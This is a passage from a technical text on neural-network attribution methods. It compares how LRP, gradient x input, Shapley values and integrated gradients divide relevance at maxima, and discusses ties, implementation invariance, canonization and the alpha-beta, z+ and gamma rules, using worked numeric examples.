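The $p$-norm of non-negative values, $\left(\sum_k a_k^p\right)^{1/p}$, equals their sum when $p = 1$ and approaches their maximum as $p$ grows. For the values 3 and 1, it is 4, 3.16 and 3.009 at $p = 1$, 2 and 4. Multiplying all the inputs by a positive factor multiplies the norm by the same factor, so by Euler's theorem the gradient × input contributions add up to the norm. Dividing each contribution by the norm gives the power share $a_i^p / \sum_k a_k^p$. Power shares are therefore the gradient × input shares when the $p$-norm replaces the maximum, and they approach the max rule as $p$ grows.

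Montavon and colleagues nevertheless recommend proportional shares for every $p$, including max-pooling. Their derivation writes the pooled value as a sum times a ratio:

$$\|a\|_p = \Big(\sum_i a_i\Big)\cdot\frac{\|a\|_p}{\|a\|_1}$$

The ratio doesn't change if the inputs swap places or are all scaled by the same factor, so it is treated as a constant. This leaves a sum to which each input contributes its own value.

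For sum-pooling, the ratio of the output to the sum of the inputs is always 1, and the derivation is exact. For a maximum, the approximation is much worse. With inputs of 3 and 1, the ratio is 0.75. Raising the 1 to 2 increases the sum from 4 to 5 but lowers the ratio to 0.6, and their product, the maximum, stays at 3. The derivation holds the ratio constant, so it ignores the drop that keeps the smaller input from affecting the maximum.

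A similar derivation for another smooth substitute for the maximum, $T \log \sum_i e^{a_i/T}$, gives softmax shares. *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* lowers all inputs by the same amount until the relevance reaches zero. The substitute's derivatives, which are the softmax shares, stay constant as the inputs fall, so each input receives its softmax share of the total relevance. At low temperatures $T$, this division approaches the max rule. Unlike power shares, softmax shares depend on the scale of the values. Multiplying inputs of 3 and 1 by ten raises the larger input's softmax share at $T = 1$ from 0.88 to almost exactly 1.

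Shapley shares come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. Here, an input's share is the average amount by which it raises the maximum when it joins, over all orders of joining, with absent inputs set to zero. If the 3 joins first, it adds 3 and the 1 adds nothing. If the 1 joins first, it adds 1 and the 3 adds 2. The shares are therefore 2.5 for the 3 and 0.5 for the 1.

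Equal shares ignore the input values. Some attribution software offers them to treat max-pooling like average pooling in the backward pass, because the max rule produces many zeros. But average pooling doesn't require equal shares. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) derives an LRP rule for average pooling that gives each input relevance in proportion to its value, since all inputs have the same weight in an average and larger ones contribute more to it.

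Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same contributions as the max rule, 3 and 0. A maximum is homogeneous, so the method reduces to gradient × input.

### The effect on the small network

At $x = (2, 1)$, the inputs to the small network's maximum are $h_1 = 3$ and $h_2 = 1$, and its relevance is 6. If $h_2$ receives a share $s$, then $h_1$ receives the rest and LRP-0 passes both amounts down as usual. Since $h_2 = 2x_1 - 3x_2 = 4 - 3$, it multiplies its relevance by 4 for $x_1$ and by −3 for $x_2$. The total contributions are

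$$x_1:\ 4 + 20s, \qquad x_2:\ 2 - 20s$$

| Shares at the maximum | Relevance of $h_1$, $h_2$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max rule | 6, 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Power, $p = 2$ | 5.4, 0.6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Power, $p = 1$ | 4.5, 1.5 | 9 | −3 | 6 |
| Equal | 3, 3 | 14 | −8 | 6 |

Conservation holds in every row, so we can't use it to decide which is best. The differences are large because the contributions to $h_2$ nearly cancel, and the normalized rule magnifies the relevance $h_2$ receives.

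Removing $x_2$ raises the score, so a negative contribution from $x_2$ makes some sense. But removing $x_1$ leaves the score unchanged, and proportional shares move its contribution further from zero, from 4 to 9.

The network's score is 8 with $x_1$ alone, 6 with $x_2$ alone and 6 with both. Averaging each input's contribution over the two orders of adding them gives Shapley values of 4 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$, the same as the max rule. Using Shapley shares at the maximum and LRP-0 everywhere else gives 7.33 and −1.33, so a rule that divides one layer fairly by some standard need not divide the whole network fairly by that standard. The max rule matches the network's Shapley values here only by coincidence. At $x = (2.5, 1)$ it gives 5 and 2, while the Shapley values are 5.5 and 1.5.

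### Shares that aren't derivatives

The gradient's rule is a special case only in the sense that it is one choice of shares at a maximum. Away from ties, it is the only choice that gives the derivative of the maximum. Proportional shares assign a backward signal of $0.75\,g_m$ to both the 3 and the 1, but slightly increasing the 1 doesn't change the maximum. These signals therefore don't measure how the score would respond to a small change.

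The gradient itself is not a special case of LRP either. The small network's gradient is $(2, 2)$, which adds up to 4, but the contributions add up to 6 for every $s$, so no choice of shares can produce it. Even in a ReLU network, recovering the gradient from an LRP-0 map requires dividing by the inputs.

### Near-ties and units that are barely on

A small change in the values can change which input is largest. With values of 3 and 2.99, the max rule assigns all the relevance to the first input, and with 3 and 3.01 it assigns all of it to the second. If the relevance is divided in proportion to the values, the first input's share changes only from 0.501 to 0.499.

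In the small network, $h_1$ and $h_2$ tie at $x = (4, 1)$. Around this point the max rule's map changes abruptly while the score barely moves from 10. The other rules avoid this jump, but some have trouble elsewhere, for example when $x_1$ rises just above 1.5 and $h_2$ switches on:

| Shares | $x = (1.505, 1)$: $h_2 = 0.01$ | $x = (3.99, 1)$: $h_1$ just ahead | $x = (4.01, 1)$: $h_2$ just ahead |
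|---|---|---|---|
| Max rule | (3.0, 2.0) | (8.0, 2.0) | (16.0, −6.0) |
| Power, $p = 1$ | (9.0, −4.0) | (12.0, −2.0) | (12.0, −2.0) |
| Power, $p = 2$ | (3.0, 2.0) | (12.0, −2.0) | (12.0, −2.0) |
| Equal | (755.5, −750.5) | (12.0, −2.0) | (12.0, −2.0) |

Just before $h_2$ switches on, the first three rules all give about 3 and 2. Proportional shares then jump to 9 and −4, for the same reason that LRP-0 jumped when $h_3$ switched on. Equal shares give $h_2$ half the relevance even though its value is 0.01, and dividing by that value produces contributions in the hundreds.

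The pattern comes from the ratio $s_i / a_i$ in the formula for $g_i$. This ratio has to stay small when $a_i$ does. As $a_i$ approaches zero, it grows without limit for equal and softmax shares and stays constant for proportional shares. For $p = 2$ it shrinks to zero, so squared shares change smoothly in both places.

In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues recommend proportional shares for the sake of continuity. They measure discontinuity by the largest change in an explanation relative to the distance between two inputs. Their example is the function $\max(a_1, a_2)$, which they build from ReLUs:

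$$\tfrac12 \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 - a_2) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{ReLU}(a_2 - a_1) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 + a_2)$$

The two gradient-based explanations that were tested change abruptly where $a_1 = a_2$. A variant of LRP that divides relevance only among positive contributions changes smoothly there. For inputs 3 and 1, it gives 2.5 and 0.5, the same as the Shapley division.

They also moved a handwritten 2 across the input of a trained network and tracked the relevance in each quarter of the image. The gradient-based explanations fluctuated strongly even though the score varied little, and only the LRP variant was reasonably continuous. But the methods differed in all their layers, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the improvement came from the treatment of maxima.

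The same applies to the heatmaps in the 2015 paper. With proportional shares for pooling, the maps for two large image classifiers covered whole objects, whereas sensitivity maps concentrated on a few pixels. The two methods also used different rules for weighted sums. The 2017 tutorial suggests building new networks with sum-pooling or average pooling instead of max-pooling to avoid the problem.

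### Exact ties and what software does

If both inputs are 3, power, softmax and Shapley shares all give each input one half. The gradient is undefined, because raising either input alone raises the maximum but lowering either input alone leaves the maximum unchanged.

Mathematicians handle such points with a set of generalized gradients, which contains the gradients at nearby points where they exist and all weighted averages of them. Near $(3, 3)$ the gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so the set contains every pair of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. These are the conditions on shares from the start of this comparison, now restricted to the tied inputs. Software has to pick one pair from the set.

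*On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (Boustany, 2024) reports that the standard libraries give the whole signal to the first of the tied inputs. For four inputs that all equal 1, this rule returns $(1, 0, 0, 0)$. The paper compares it with an equal split, which returns $(0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25)$.

Ties are common in images. In a uniform area, such as the black background of a handwritten digit, neighbouring patches are identical and a filter responds equally to all of them. Which patch receives the signal makes little difference to training, because the derivative for a filter's weight sums the contributions from all positions, and identical patches contribute equally. In a heatmap, however, the choice determines which pixels are highlighted, and always picking the first tied input favours one corner of each pooling window.

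To measure the effect on training, Boustany compared weight gradients under both rules in a small digit classifier with 1,000 random sets of weights, using 32-bit numbers. About 98.8% of the differences were the size of rounding errors, and the remaining 1.2% were around a thousandth. In a larger network for small photographs, the difference exceeded his threshold for hardware noise in 47% of the training batches at 32-bit precision, all of them at 16 bits and none at 64 bits.

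These discrepancies didn't affect the trained networks. Boustany also tried exaggerated mixtures of the two rules, which give the first input a weight of $1 - \beta$ and the equal split a weight of $\beta$. Test accuracy was stable for $\beta$ from 0 to 100, and training became unstable only at much larger values, above 1,000 at 16-bit precision. He recommends the equal split because it has the smallest norm, although the standard rule did just as well in his experiments.

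A ReLU is also a maximum, of $z$ and 0, with a tie at $z = 0$. *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (2021) explains that any derivative from 0 to 1 is legitimate there, and that both PyTorch and TensorFlow use 0. The paper proves that, in exact arithmetic, the choice matters only for a set of weights with measure zero. Its original experiments suggested that the choice had a substantial effect on training, but Boustany reports that the group later published a correction saying the effect was much smaller.

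The derivative that software returns at a tie depends on how the function is coded. *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (2020) describes the software's ReLU as two formulas, $x$ for positive inputs and 0 for the rest. The software differentiates whichever formula applies to the input, so the derivative at zero is 0. *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2020) points out that a program could equally well use the formula $x$ at zero, which would compute the same function but return a derivative of 1 there.

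This can produce a wrong derivative even when the function has no kink. Kakade and Lee (2018), in *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs*, write the function $f(x) = x$ as

$$x = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

The function $x$ has a derivative of 1 everywhere. When it was written using two ReLUs, however, TensorFlow and PyTorch returned 0 at $x = 0$, because they assigned a derivative of 0 to both ReLUs. Multiplying this version by −9 and adding $10x$ gives $x$ again, but the software returned a derivative of 10 at $x = 0$.

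Choosing a different value for $\mathrm{ReLU}'(0)$ doesn't solve the problem. Setting it to $1/2$ gives the correct derivative in both examples, but $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x)) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ also equals $x$. If $\mathrm{ReLU}'(0) = c$, the chain rule gives this expression a derivative of $c^2 + c$ at zero, which equals the correct value of 1 only for $c = (\sqrt5 - 1)/2 \approx 0.618$.

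Kakade and Lee instead propose picking a random direction and differentiating the formulas that would apply if the input moved slightly that way. In the example, any small movement switches on exactly one of the two ReLUs, so the derivative is 1 either way. Kakade and Lee prove that their method returns a valid generalized gradient with at most six times the computation needed to evaluate the function, provided the programmer has written each basic function in a suitable form.

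Multiplying by the input can hide such an error without removing it. In the example, $x$ is zero, so its contribution is zero whatever the derivative is. But suppose $x$ is a hidden value equal to $u - v$, with $u = v = 5$, and is also the score. The correct gradient × input contributions of $u$ and $v$ are 5 and −5. If the network passes $x$ through the two ReLUs, the software's derivative of 0 turns both contributions into 0. Both pairs of contributions add up to the correct score, 0.

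### Negative values and other baselines

Power shares require non-negative values, which a ReLU guarantees but not every pool has. For values of −1 and −3, the maximum is −1, but its proportional share is $(-1)/(-4) = 0.25$. Raising $p$ lowers that share further, to 0.012 at $p = 4$. For values of 3 and −1, the proportional shares are 1.5 and −0.5, which breaks the condition that shares can't be negative.

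The max rule and softmax shares work for inputs of any sign. For inputs of −1 and −3, softmax gives the −1 a share of 0.88, while the Shapley division gives both inputs equal shares. With an absent input set to zero, the maximum stays at zero until both inputs are present and then drops to −1, so each input gets half of the drop.

Hobson proposes a "radial" rule that treats zero as a special point. Its shares are non-negative and add up to 1, and a negative value contributes nothing to a positive maximum. He also wants the rules for maxima and activation functions to agree whenever an activation function is a maximum with constants. He found this very hard to achieve in general with anything but the gradient's rules. He suspects that the radial rule agrees with the slope rule for a maximum of two values, but his only reason is that their graphs look alike.

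The ReLU, $\max(z, 0)$, is a simple test of this kind. When $z$ is positive, all the relevance should go to $z$ and none to the constant 0. The max rule, power shares and Shapley shares satisfy this. At $z = 3$ and $T = 1$, softmax gives the constant about 5% of the relevance, and equal shares give it half.

A baseline other than zero creates a different problem, because the method then has to divide a change in the maximum. In the early version of DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues attribute the whole change to the current winner. The winner's multiplier is the change in the maximum divided by the change in the winner:

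$$\text{multiplier of the winner} = \frac{\Delta m}{\Delta a_{\text{winner}}}$$

Suppose the values are $(3, 5)$ for the baseline and $(3, 1)$ for the input. The maximum falls from 5 to 3 because the second value drops. The first value is now the larger one, but it hasn't changed, so the rule divides −2 by zero. If the first value had risen to 3.01, the multiplier would be $-1.99 / 0.01 = -199$, and the rule would attribute the entire drop to a value that rose.

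The same paper's rule for maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums, gives a sensible answer here. A plain maximum is the simplest maxout unit. The rule follows the straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the weights of whichever sum is largest at each point, as integrated gradients would. The second value is the largest for the first half of the line, as it falls from 5 to 3, so its multiplier is 0.5. Its contribution is therefore $0.5 \cdot (-4) = -2$, and the first value's contribution is 0.

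The division among winners also fails at ties, because the formula treats every input that equals the maximum as a winner. Moving from $(0, 0)$ to $(3, 3)$ gives each input a contribution of 3, although the maximum rises by only 3. Shrikumar and colleagues allow the software's gradient to replace this equality test, which avoids the double counting because the gradient either selects one winner or splits the signal among them.

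### A maximum over backward paths

All these rules concern a maximum that the network itself computes. A method can also introduce a maximum into the backward pass, even if the network contains none. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2023) replaces the sum over all paths in the path form of the chain rule with a maximum. The result is the largest product of derivatives along any single path.

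In the small network at $x = (1, 2)$, the units $h_1$ and $h_3$ are both on. The two active paths from $x_1$ have products of 2 and −4, and those from $x_2$ have products of 2 and 4:

| Combination of the paths | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sum (the gradient) | −2 | 6 |
| Maximum | 2 | 4 |

Raising $x_1$ lowers the score overall, even though the strongest positive path from $x_1$ raises it. The method therefore describes the route that the gradient takes through the network and can't replace the gradient as a measure of sensitivity.

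A backward pass can find the strongest path without listing every path if multiplication distributes over the operation that combines the paths. Two operations with this property and a few related ones form a semiring. Ordinary backpropagation uses the semiring of addition and multiplication.

Multiplication distributes over the maximum when the factors are non-negative, but this can fail when they are negative. Suppose two paths have products of 2 and 3 and then share a derivative of −1. The complete products are −2 and −3, so the maximum is −2, but a pass that kept only the 3 would return −3. A pass with signed derivatives therefore also needs to track the smallest product. Du and colleagues mention a variant that uses absolute values, which avoids this problem.

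Du and colleagues used the method to study transformers, the networks behind most language models. In a transformer's attention layer, every token (a word or part of a word) has a query, a key and a value. The layer compares queries with keys to determine how much of each value to pass on, and a skip connection carries the token's representation past the layer. The researchers looked at whether the strongest path goes through the query, the key, the value or the skip connection.

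The first experiment used a one-layer transformer trained to tell whether the first number in a sequence of ten appears again. A natural solution is to compare the first number's query with the keys of the others. As expected, the strongest path from the first number went through its query, and the highest value overall went through the key of the repeated number. The model had perfect validation accuracy, so it had learned the task. But the paths weren't disabled to confirm that the model needed them, so the experiment only shows agreement with the expected solution.

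The second experiment used a six-layer version of the language model BERT on 670 English sentences with a missing verb. Each sentence contained a distracting noun whose number differed from the subject's, as in "albums produced by this band". The score was the difference between the log probabilities of the correct and incorrect verb forms.

For subjects, the strongest path ran mostly through the skip connections until the last layer, where it went entirely through attention, with 76% passing through the keys. Averaged over all tokens, the strongest path mostly took the skip connection in every layer. The distracting nouns followed the same pattern as the subjects but with smaller values. Du and colleagues speculate that BERT uses the keys to weigh subjects against distractors.

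Another semiring uses entropy to measure how evenly the gradient spreads over the paths. The researchers expected harder tasks to require more paths and therefore have higher entropy. To test this, they trained two-layer transformers on artificial tasks and measured difficulty by how much data the models needed to learn each one. Instead, entropy seemed to fall as difficulty rose for tasks with two possible answers, while in a family of counting tasks it first fell and then rose.

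## Rewriting the network without changing its function

Many different networks can compute the same function. A maximum, for example, doesn't need a layer of its own, because weighted sums and a single ReLU can produce it in two ways:

$$\max(a, b) = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$$

The first form starts with $a$ and adds the amount by which $b$ exceeds it, if any. The second does the same with $a$ and $b$ swapped. An attribution method has implementation invariance if it gives the same attributions for any two networks whose outputs agree on every input. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed this property as an axiom in the paper that introduced integrated gradients.

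The gradient satisfies the axiom wherever the function is differentiable. A derivative is the limit

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} = \lim_{t \to 0} \frac{S(x + t\,e_i) - S(x)}{t}$$

where $e_i$ is a step of 1 in input $i$ alone. Only outputs appear in this formula, so networks with the same outputs have the same derivatives. The chain rule uses different intermediate numbers in each network, but it always arrives at this limit. (Software can still return different derivatives at exact ties.) Gradient × input and integrated gradients inherit the property, because they need only the gradient, the input and in one case a baseline.

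Relevance rules can give different results for two networks that compute the same function. They divide relevance one layer at a time, so the result can depend on how the designer split the function into layers.

### The two forms of the maximum

When $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, the ReLU in the first form is off, and $a$ receives the whole output of 3 as relevance. In the second form the output is $1 + 2$, so $b$ receives 1 directly and the ReLU receives 2. The ReLU's weighted sum is $3 - 1$, so LRP-0 divides the ReLU's relevance into 3 for $a$ and −1 for $b$, which cancels the 1 that $b$ received directly and leaves it with 0, as in the first form.

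A rule that counts only positive contributions sends the ReLU's whole relevance to $a$, so nothing cancels:

| Rule | $a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a)$ | $b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$ |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Positive contributions only | (3, 0) | (2, 1) |

The earlier version with three ReLUs gave 2.5 and 0.5 under the positive-only rule, so this rule has now produced three different answers for the same function at the same input. The rule also assigns more relevance to an input when it is outside the ReLU. With $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, it gives (1, 2) for the first form and (0, 3) for the second.

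The results in the first row agree because, in networks of weighted sums, ReLUs and maxima, LRP-0 equals gradient × input if every bias keeps its own share of the relevance. Gradient × input depends only on the function and the input, so in these networks LRP-0 does too.

### The argument against LRP and DeepLIFT

Sundararajan and colleagues nevertheless concluded that LRP and DeepLIFT violate the axiom. Their argument runs as follows:

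1. Attribution means assigning credit or blame for the output to the inputs. This definition doesn't mention how the network computes the output.
2. Two networks that compute the same function should therefore receive the same attributions.
3. Gradients meet this requirement because of the chain rule.
4. LRP and DeepLIFT replace derivatives with "discrete gradients", which are ratios of differences between two separate points. They combine these ratios layer by layer, but the chain rule doesn't hold for them in general.
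5. The two methods can therefore give different attributions to equivalent networks.

They support the second step with a practical concern. A network often has more adjustable weights than its function requires, so two sets of weights can compute the same function. Training may arrive at either set, depending on the random starting weights, and they think an attribution shouldn't depend on that. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* similarly defends the axiom by arguing that, without it, attributions could carry information about the architecture.

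The formula they print for the fourth step doesn't show the failure. It considers a single intermediate value $h$ between $g$ and $f$, where

$$\frac{\Delta f}{\Delta h}\cdot\frac{\Delta h}{\Delta g} = \frac{\Delta f}{\Delta g}$$

holds whenever the differences aren't zero, because $\Delta h$ cancels. Problems arise when several units feed the next one, as in their counterexample:

$$\text{Network A:}\quad S = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - 1\big)$$

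$$\text{Network B:}\quad S = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

If $x_1$ is at least 1, both networks subtract 1 from it and the formulas agree. If $x_1$ is smaller, both outputs are 0. At $x = (3, 1)$ the output is 1, and with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ the rules give the following attributions:

| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
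| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP-0, bias left out of the denominator | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP-0, bias included | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Gradient × input | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |

The DeepLIFT row confirms the objection. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, the weighted sum entering Network B's last ReLU starts at 0, falls to −1/3 and then rises to 1, so the unit is off for the first half of the line. DeepLIFT uses only the endpoints, 0 and 1, and gives the unit a multiplier of 1. Integrated gradients averages the unit's slope along the line and gets 1/2. In Network A the sum rises steadily from −1 to 1, so DeepLIFT gets the correct average from the endpoints.

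For LRP, the counterexample works only if the rule leaves out the bias. With the bias in the denominator, the inputs receive 3 and −1 in both networks, and the bias receives the remaining −1. The difference is that the bias belongs to the last unit in Network A and to the unit that receives $x_1$ in Network B. A method that spreads each bias equally over its unit's inputs would make the input relevances differ again, with (2.5, −1.5) for A and (2, −1) for B.

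In network A, deconvolution and guided backpropagation always give $x_2$ a value of zero, even where raising $x_2$ lowers the output, because the backward signal that reaches $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ is never positive. If the inputs can't be negative, as with pixel brightness, deleting this ReLU doesn't affect the output, but it changes the value for $x_2$ at $(3, 1)$ from 0 to −1.

Accepting implementation invariance narrows the choice of method but leaves several options. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem by Eric Friedman, from the economics of cost sharing. According to the theorem, only methods that integrate the gradient along some path from the baseline to the input combine implementation invariance with completeness, linearity and zero attribution for variables that the function ignores. Sundararajan and colleagues add that averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value,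 also have these properties. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both depend only on the function, but they divided the maximum of 3 and 1 differently. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between such results "somewhat subjective".

### How far LRP satisfies the axiom

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the 2026 taxonomy, gives a more favourable verdict. It describes LRP as implementation invariant only for the standard rules in specific families of architectures, and warns that custom rules can break this invariance. Its summary table lists LRP as invariant with "standard rules" and DeepLIFT as invariant with Rescale.

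The taxonomy's entry for DeepLIFT is wrong, since the counterexample uses that rule. The entry also conflicts with the taxonomy's remark that a discrete-gradient method on a ReLU network can account for the whole output without being invariant. The classification of LRP is right for LRP-0 in ReLU networks whose biases keep their shares of the relevance, but not for all the common rules and architectures.

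The stabilizing constant of LRP-ε is enough to break the property. In the small network, we can divide the weights into $h_1$ and $h_2$ by 100 and raise the weight on $m$ from 2 to 200:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.01x_1 + 0.01x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.02x_1 - 0.03x_2), \quad S = 200m + 4h_3$$

The function is the same, and LRP-0 still gives 4 and 2 at $(2, 1)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, however, the attributions fall from 3.81 and 1.90 to 0.91 and 0.45. The weighted sum of $h_1$ is now 0.03, which is small compared with $\varepsilon$, so most of its relevance disappears. A fixed $\varepsilon$ makes the attributions depend on the kind of redundancy in the weights that concerned Sundararajan and colleagues.

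Curved activation functions create another dependence, because the hyperbolic tangent is a rescaled sigmoid:

$$\tanh(z) = 2\,\sigma(2z) - 1$$

For $S = \tanh(x_1) + \tanh(x_2)$ at $(2, 0.5)$, LRP-0 gave 0.96 and 0.46. If we build the same function from sigmoids, the attributions become 1.96 and 1.46 with the bias in the denominator, or 0.82 and 0.61 without it. Gradient × input gives 0.14 and 0.39 in every case. The slope rule's advantage on this example was that it gave each input exactly what that input added to the score. This advantage therefore depended on writing the function with hyperbolic tangents.

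Products cause the same problem without any biases or activation functions. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) considers the function $x_1x_2x_3$ at a point where it equals 24. The usual LRP rule for a product gives each factor half the relevance. Computing $(x_1x_2)x_3$ gives attributions of 6, 6 and 12, while computing $x_1(x_2x_3)$ gives 12, 6 and 6. Gradient × input gives 24 to every factor in both cases, so it is invariant, but its attributions add up to 72 instead of 24. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives 8 to each factor in both cases, so here it is invariant and its attributions add up to 24.

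### Explaining the function or the computation

Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2023), a group that includes inventors of LRP, acknowledge this dependence in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*. They agree that invariance is desirable from a functional perspective, but they describe LRP and similar methods as explaining a prediction by passing messages through the network, a process that the network's structure affects "by design". They also cite an earlier comparison in which two implementations of the same function received very different relevances.

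This reply rejects the second step of the argument. Networks that compute the same function can reach their output in different ways, so explanations of how they reached it can differ too. A network that computes $b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$ starts with 1 from $b$ and adds 2 because $a$ is larger, and the attribution (2, 1) describes those steps. But people usually read a heatmap as showing which inputs mattered to the output, and the reply is less convincing under that reading.

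An experiment in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) shows how far the two readings can differ. It uses classifiers in which some image regions have no connection to the output, so any attribution to those regions is an error. A linear layer added before the classification layers brings in signals from these regions and then cancels them, which leaves the function unchanged. Under the positive-only rule, nearly all the attribution then moves to the disconnected regions.

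Two inputs are enough to reproduce the effect. Suppose the output is $x_1$, but the network computes it as

$$u = x_1 + 100x_2, \qquad v = 100x_2, \qquad S = u - v$$

At $(3, 1)$, $u$ is 103, $v$ is 100 and the output is 3. The positive-only rule sends all the relevance to $u$ and divides it between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the ratio 3 to 100, so they receive 0.09 and 2.91. LRP-0 gives them 3 and 0, because the relevance that $x_2$ receives through $u$ cancels the relevance it receives through $v$. The network carries $x_2$ through its layers, but changing $x_2$ never affects the output. The positive-only result is incomplete even as an account of the computation, because it leaves out the subtraction that makes $x_2$ irrelevant.

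Pahde and colleagues propose a remedy called canonization, which rewrites a network in a standard form before applying LRP. Their main target is batch normalization, a layer that subtracts a stored average from each value and rescales the result. These operations are fixed after training, so one can merge them into a neighbouring layer of weighted sums.

Merging layers can change the relevance that LRP-0 assigns to each input. For example, a normalization layer might subtract 2 from $x_1$ before the next layer adds $x_2$. At $(3, 1)$, the output is $(3 - 2) + 1 = 2$. If LRP-0 leaves biases out of the denominator, each input receives 1. Merging gives a single layer, $x_1 + x_2 - 2$, and the same rule then assigns 1.5 to $x_1$ and 0.5 to $x_2$. If the denominator includes the bias, $x_1$ receives 3, $x_2$ receives 1 and the bias receives −2, whether or not the layers are merged.

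Merging is straightforward when the normalization comes directly before or after a weighted sum, apart from some complications at the edges of images. In DenseNets, a ReLU comes between them. Pahde and colleagues therefore swap the order of the normalization and the ReLU, replacing the ReLU with a function that has an adjustable threshold, and then merge. They tested canonization on four image classifiers and a network that answers questions about images. It generally helped with all of them, although the effect varied with the aspect of explanation quality they measured.

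Canonization makes attributions comparable between networks that differ only in how they arrange these layers, but it doesn't give LRP implementation invariance in general. Merging would not change networks A and B or the two forms of the maximum, because none of them contains batch normalization. Canonization also requires choosing a standard form, and in the example above that choice changes the attributions from (1, 1) to (1.5, 0.5).

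### Hobson's consistency conditions

Hobson's two conditions are weaker than full implementation invariance. Each applies to a layer that can be described in two ways and requires the backward pass to give the same result under both descriptions.

One condition is the earlier test with a constant factor, which both the gradient and LRP-0 pass. The other concerns the maximum of $z$ and a constant $c$. This maximum is also an activation function, $f(z) = \max(z, c)$. Hobson requires $f(0) = 0$, so $c$ can't be positive. When $c = 0$, $f$ is the ReLU.

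The following table shows what each rule passes back at $z = -3$ if the incoming signal is 1:

| Rule | $\max(z, 0)$ | $\max(z, -1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Max rule | 0 | 0 |
| Derivative | 0 | 0 |
| Slope | 0 | 1/3 |
| Repeat | 1 | 1 |

The derivative rule always agrees with the max rule away from ties, because both differentiate the same function. The repeat rule doesn't match the max rule even for the ReLU. The slope rule matches it for the ReLU, but not when the constant in the max is −1 instead of 0. In that case, when $z$ is below −1, the max rule gives everything to the constant, while the slope rule still sends a signal to $z$. LRP-0 behaves the same way, since it is the slope rule in different variables.

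This supports Hobson's remark that little besides the gradient's rules meets the condition. A different rule for the maximum wouldn't make the slope rule work either. The maximum of −3 and −1, for example, is −1. If we treat −1 as the constant, the slope rule passes a third of the signal to −3, giving it a relevance of $-3 \cdot \tfrac13 = -1$. If we treat −3 as the constant, the slope rule passes the whole signal to −1, giving it a relevance of −1 too. Each input would have to receive all the relevance, so no rule whose shares add up to 1 can agree with the slope rule here. This rules out the match Hobson suspected between the slope rule and his radial rule.

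## Rules that treat positive and negative contributions differently

When a network added a large signal and then subtracted it, the positive-only rule attributed nearly all of the output to an input that did not affect the output. Researchers still use this rule and similar ones on large image classifiers because LRP-0 produces very large shares when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel.

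For example, at $x = (2, 1)$ the inputs to the unit $h_2$ contribute 4 and −3, so its value is 1. If $h_2$ receives a relevance of 1, LRP-0 passes on 4 and −3. These shares add up to 1, but their absolute values add up to 7, and the next layer down can magnify them again.

### The αβ, z+ and γ rules

Bach and colleagues proposed the αβ rule in their original work on LRP. It divides a unit's relevance among the positive contributions and, separately, among the negative ones. With $c_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ for a contribution, and $c^+$ and $c^-$ for its positive and negative parts, the rule is

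$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha\,\frac{c_{ij}^+}{\sum_k c_{kj}^+} - \beta\,\frac{c_{ij}^-}{\sum_k c_{kj}^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, a setting known as α2β1, the positive contributions share twice the unit's relevance, and the negative ones share the unit's relevance with its sign reversed. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives the positive-only rule, usually called z+, in which the negative contributions receive no relevance.

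The γ rule keeps a single denominator but enlarges every positive contribution by a factor of $1 + \gamma$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{c_{ij} + \gamma\,c_{ij}^+}{\sum_k \left(c_{kj} + \gamma\,c_{kj}^+\right)}\,R_j$$

At $\gamma = 0$ the rule is LRP-0. As $\gamma$ grows, it approaches z+, as Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) note in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*. For $h_2$, setting $\gamma = 1$ doubles the positive contribution from 4 to 8, so the denominator is $8 - 3 = 5$ and the shares are 1.6 and −0.6.

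The following table compares the rules for a unit with a relevance of 1:

| Contributions | LRP-0 | z+ | α2β1 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and −3 | (4, −3) | (1, 0) | (2, −1) | (1.6, −0.6) |
| 5 and −4.99 | (500, −499) | (1, 0) | (2, −1) | (1.996, −0.996) |
| 4 and −0.01 | (1.003, −0.003) | (1, 0) | (2, −1) | (1.001, −0.001) |

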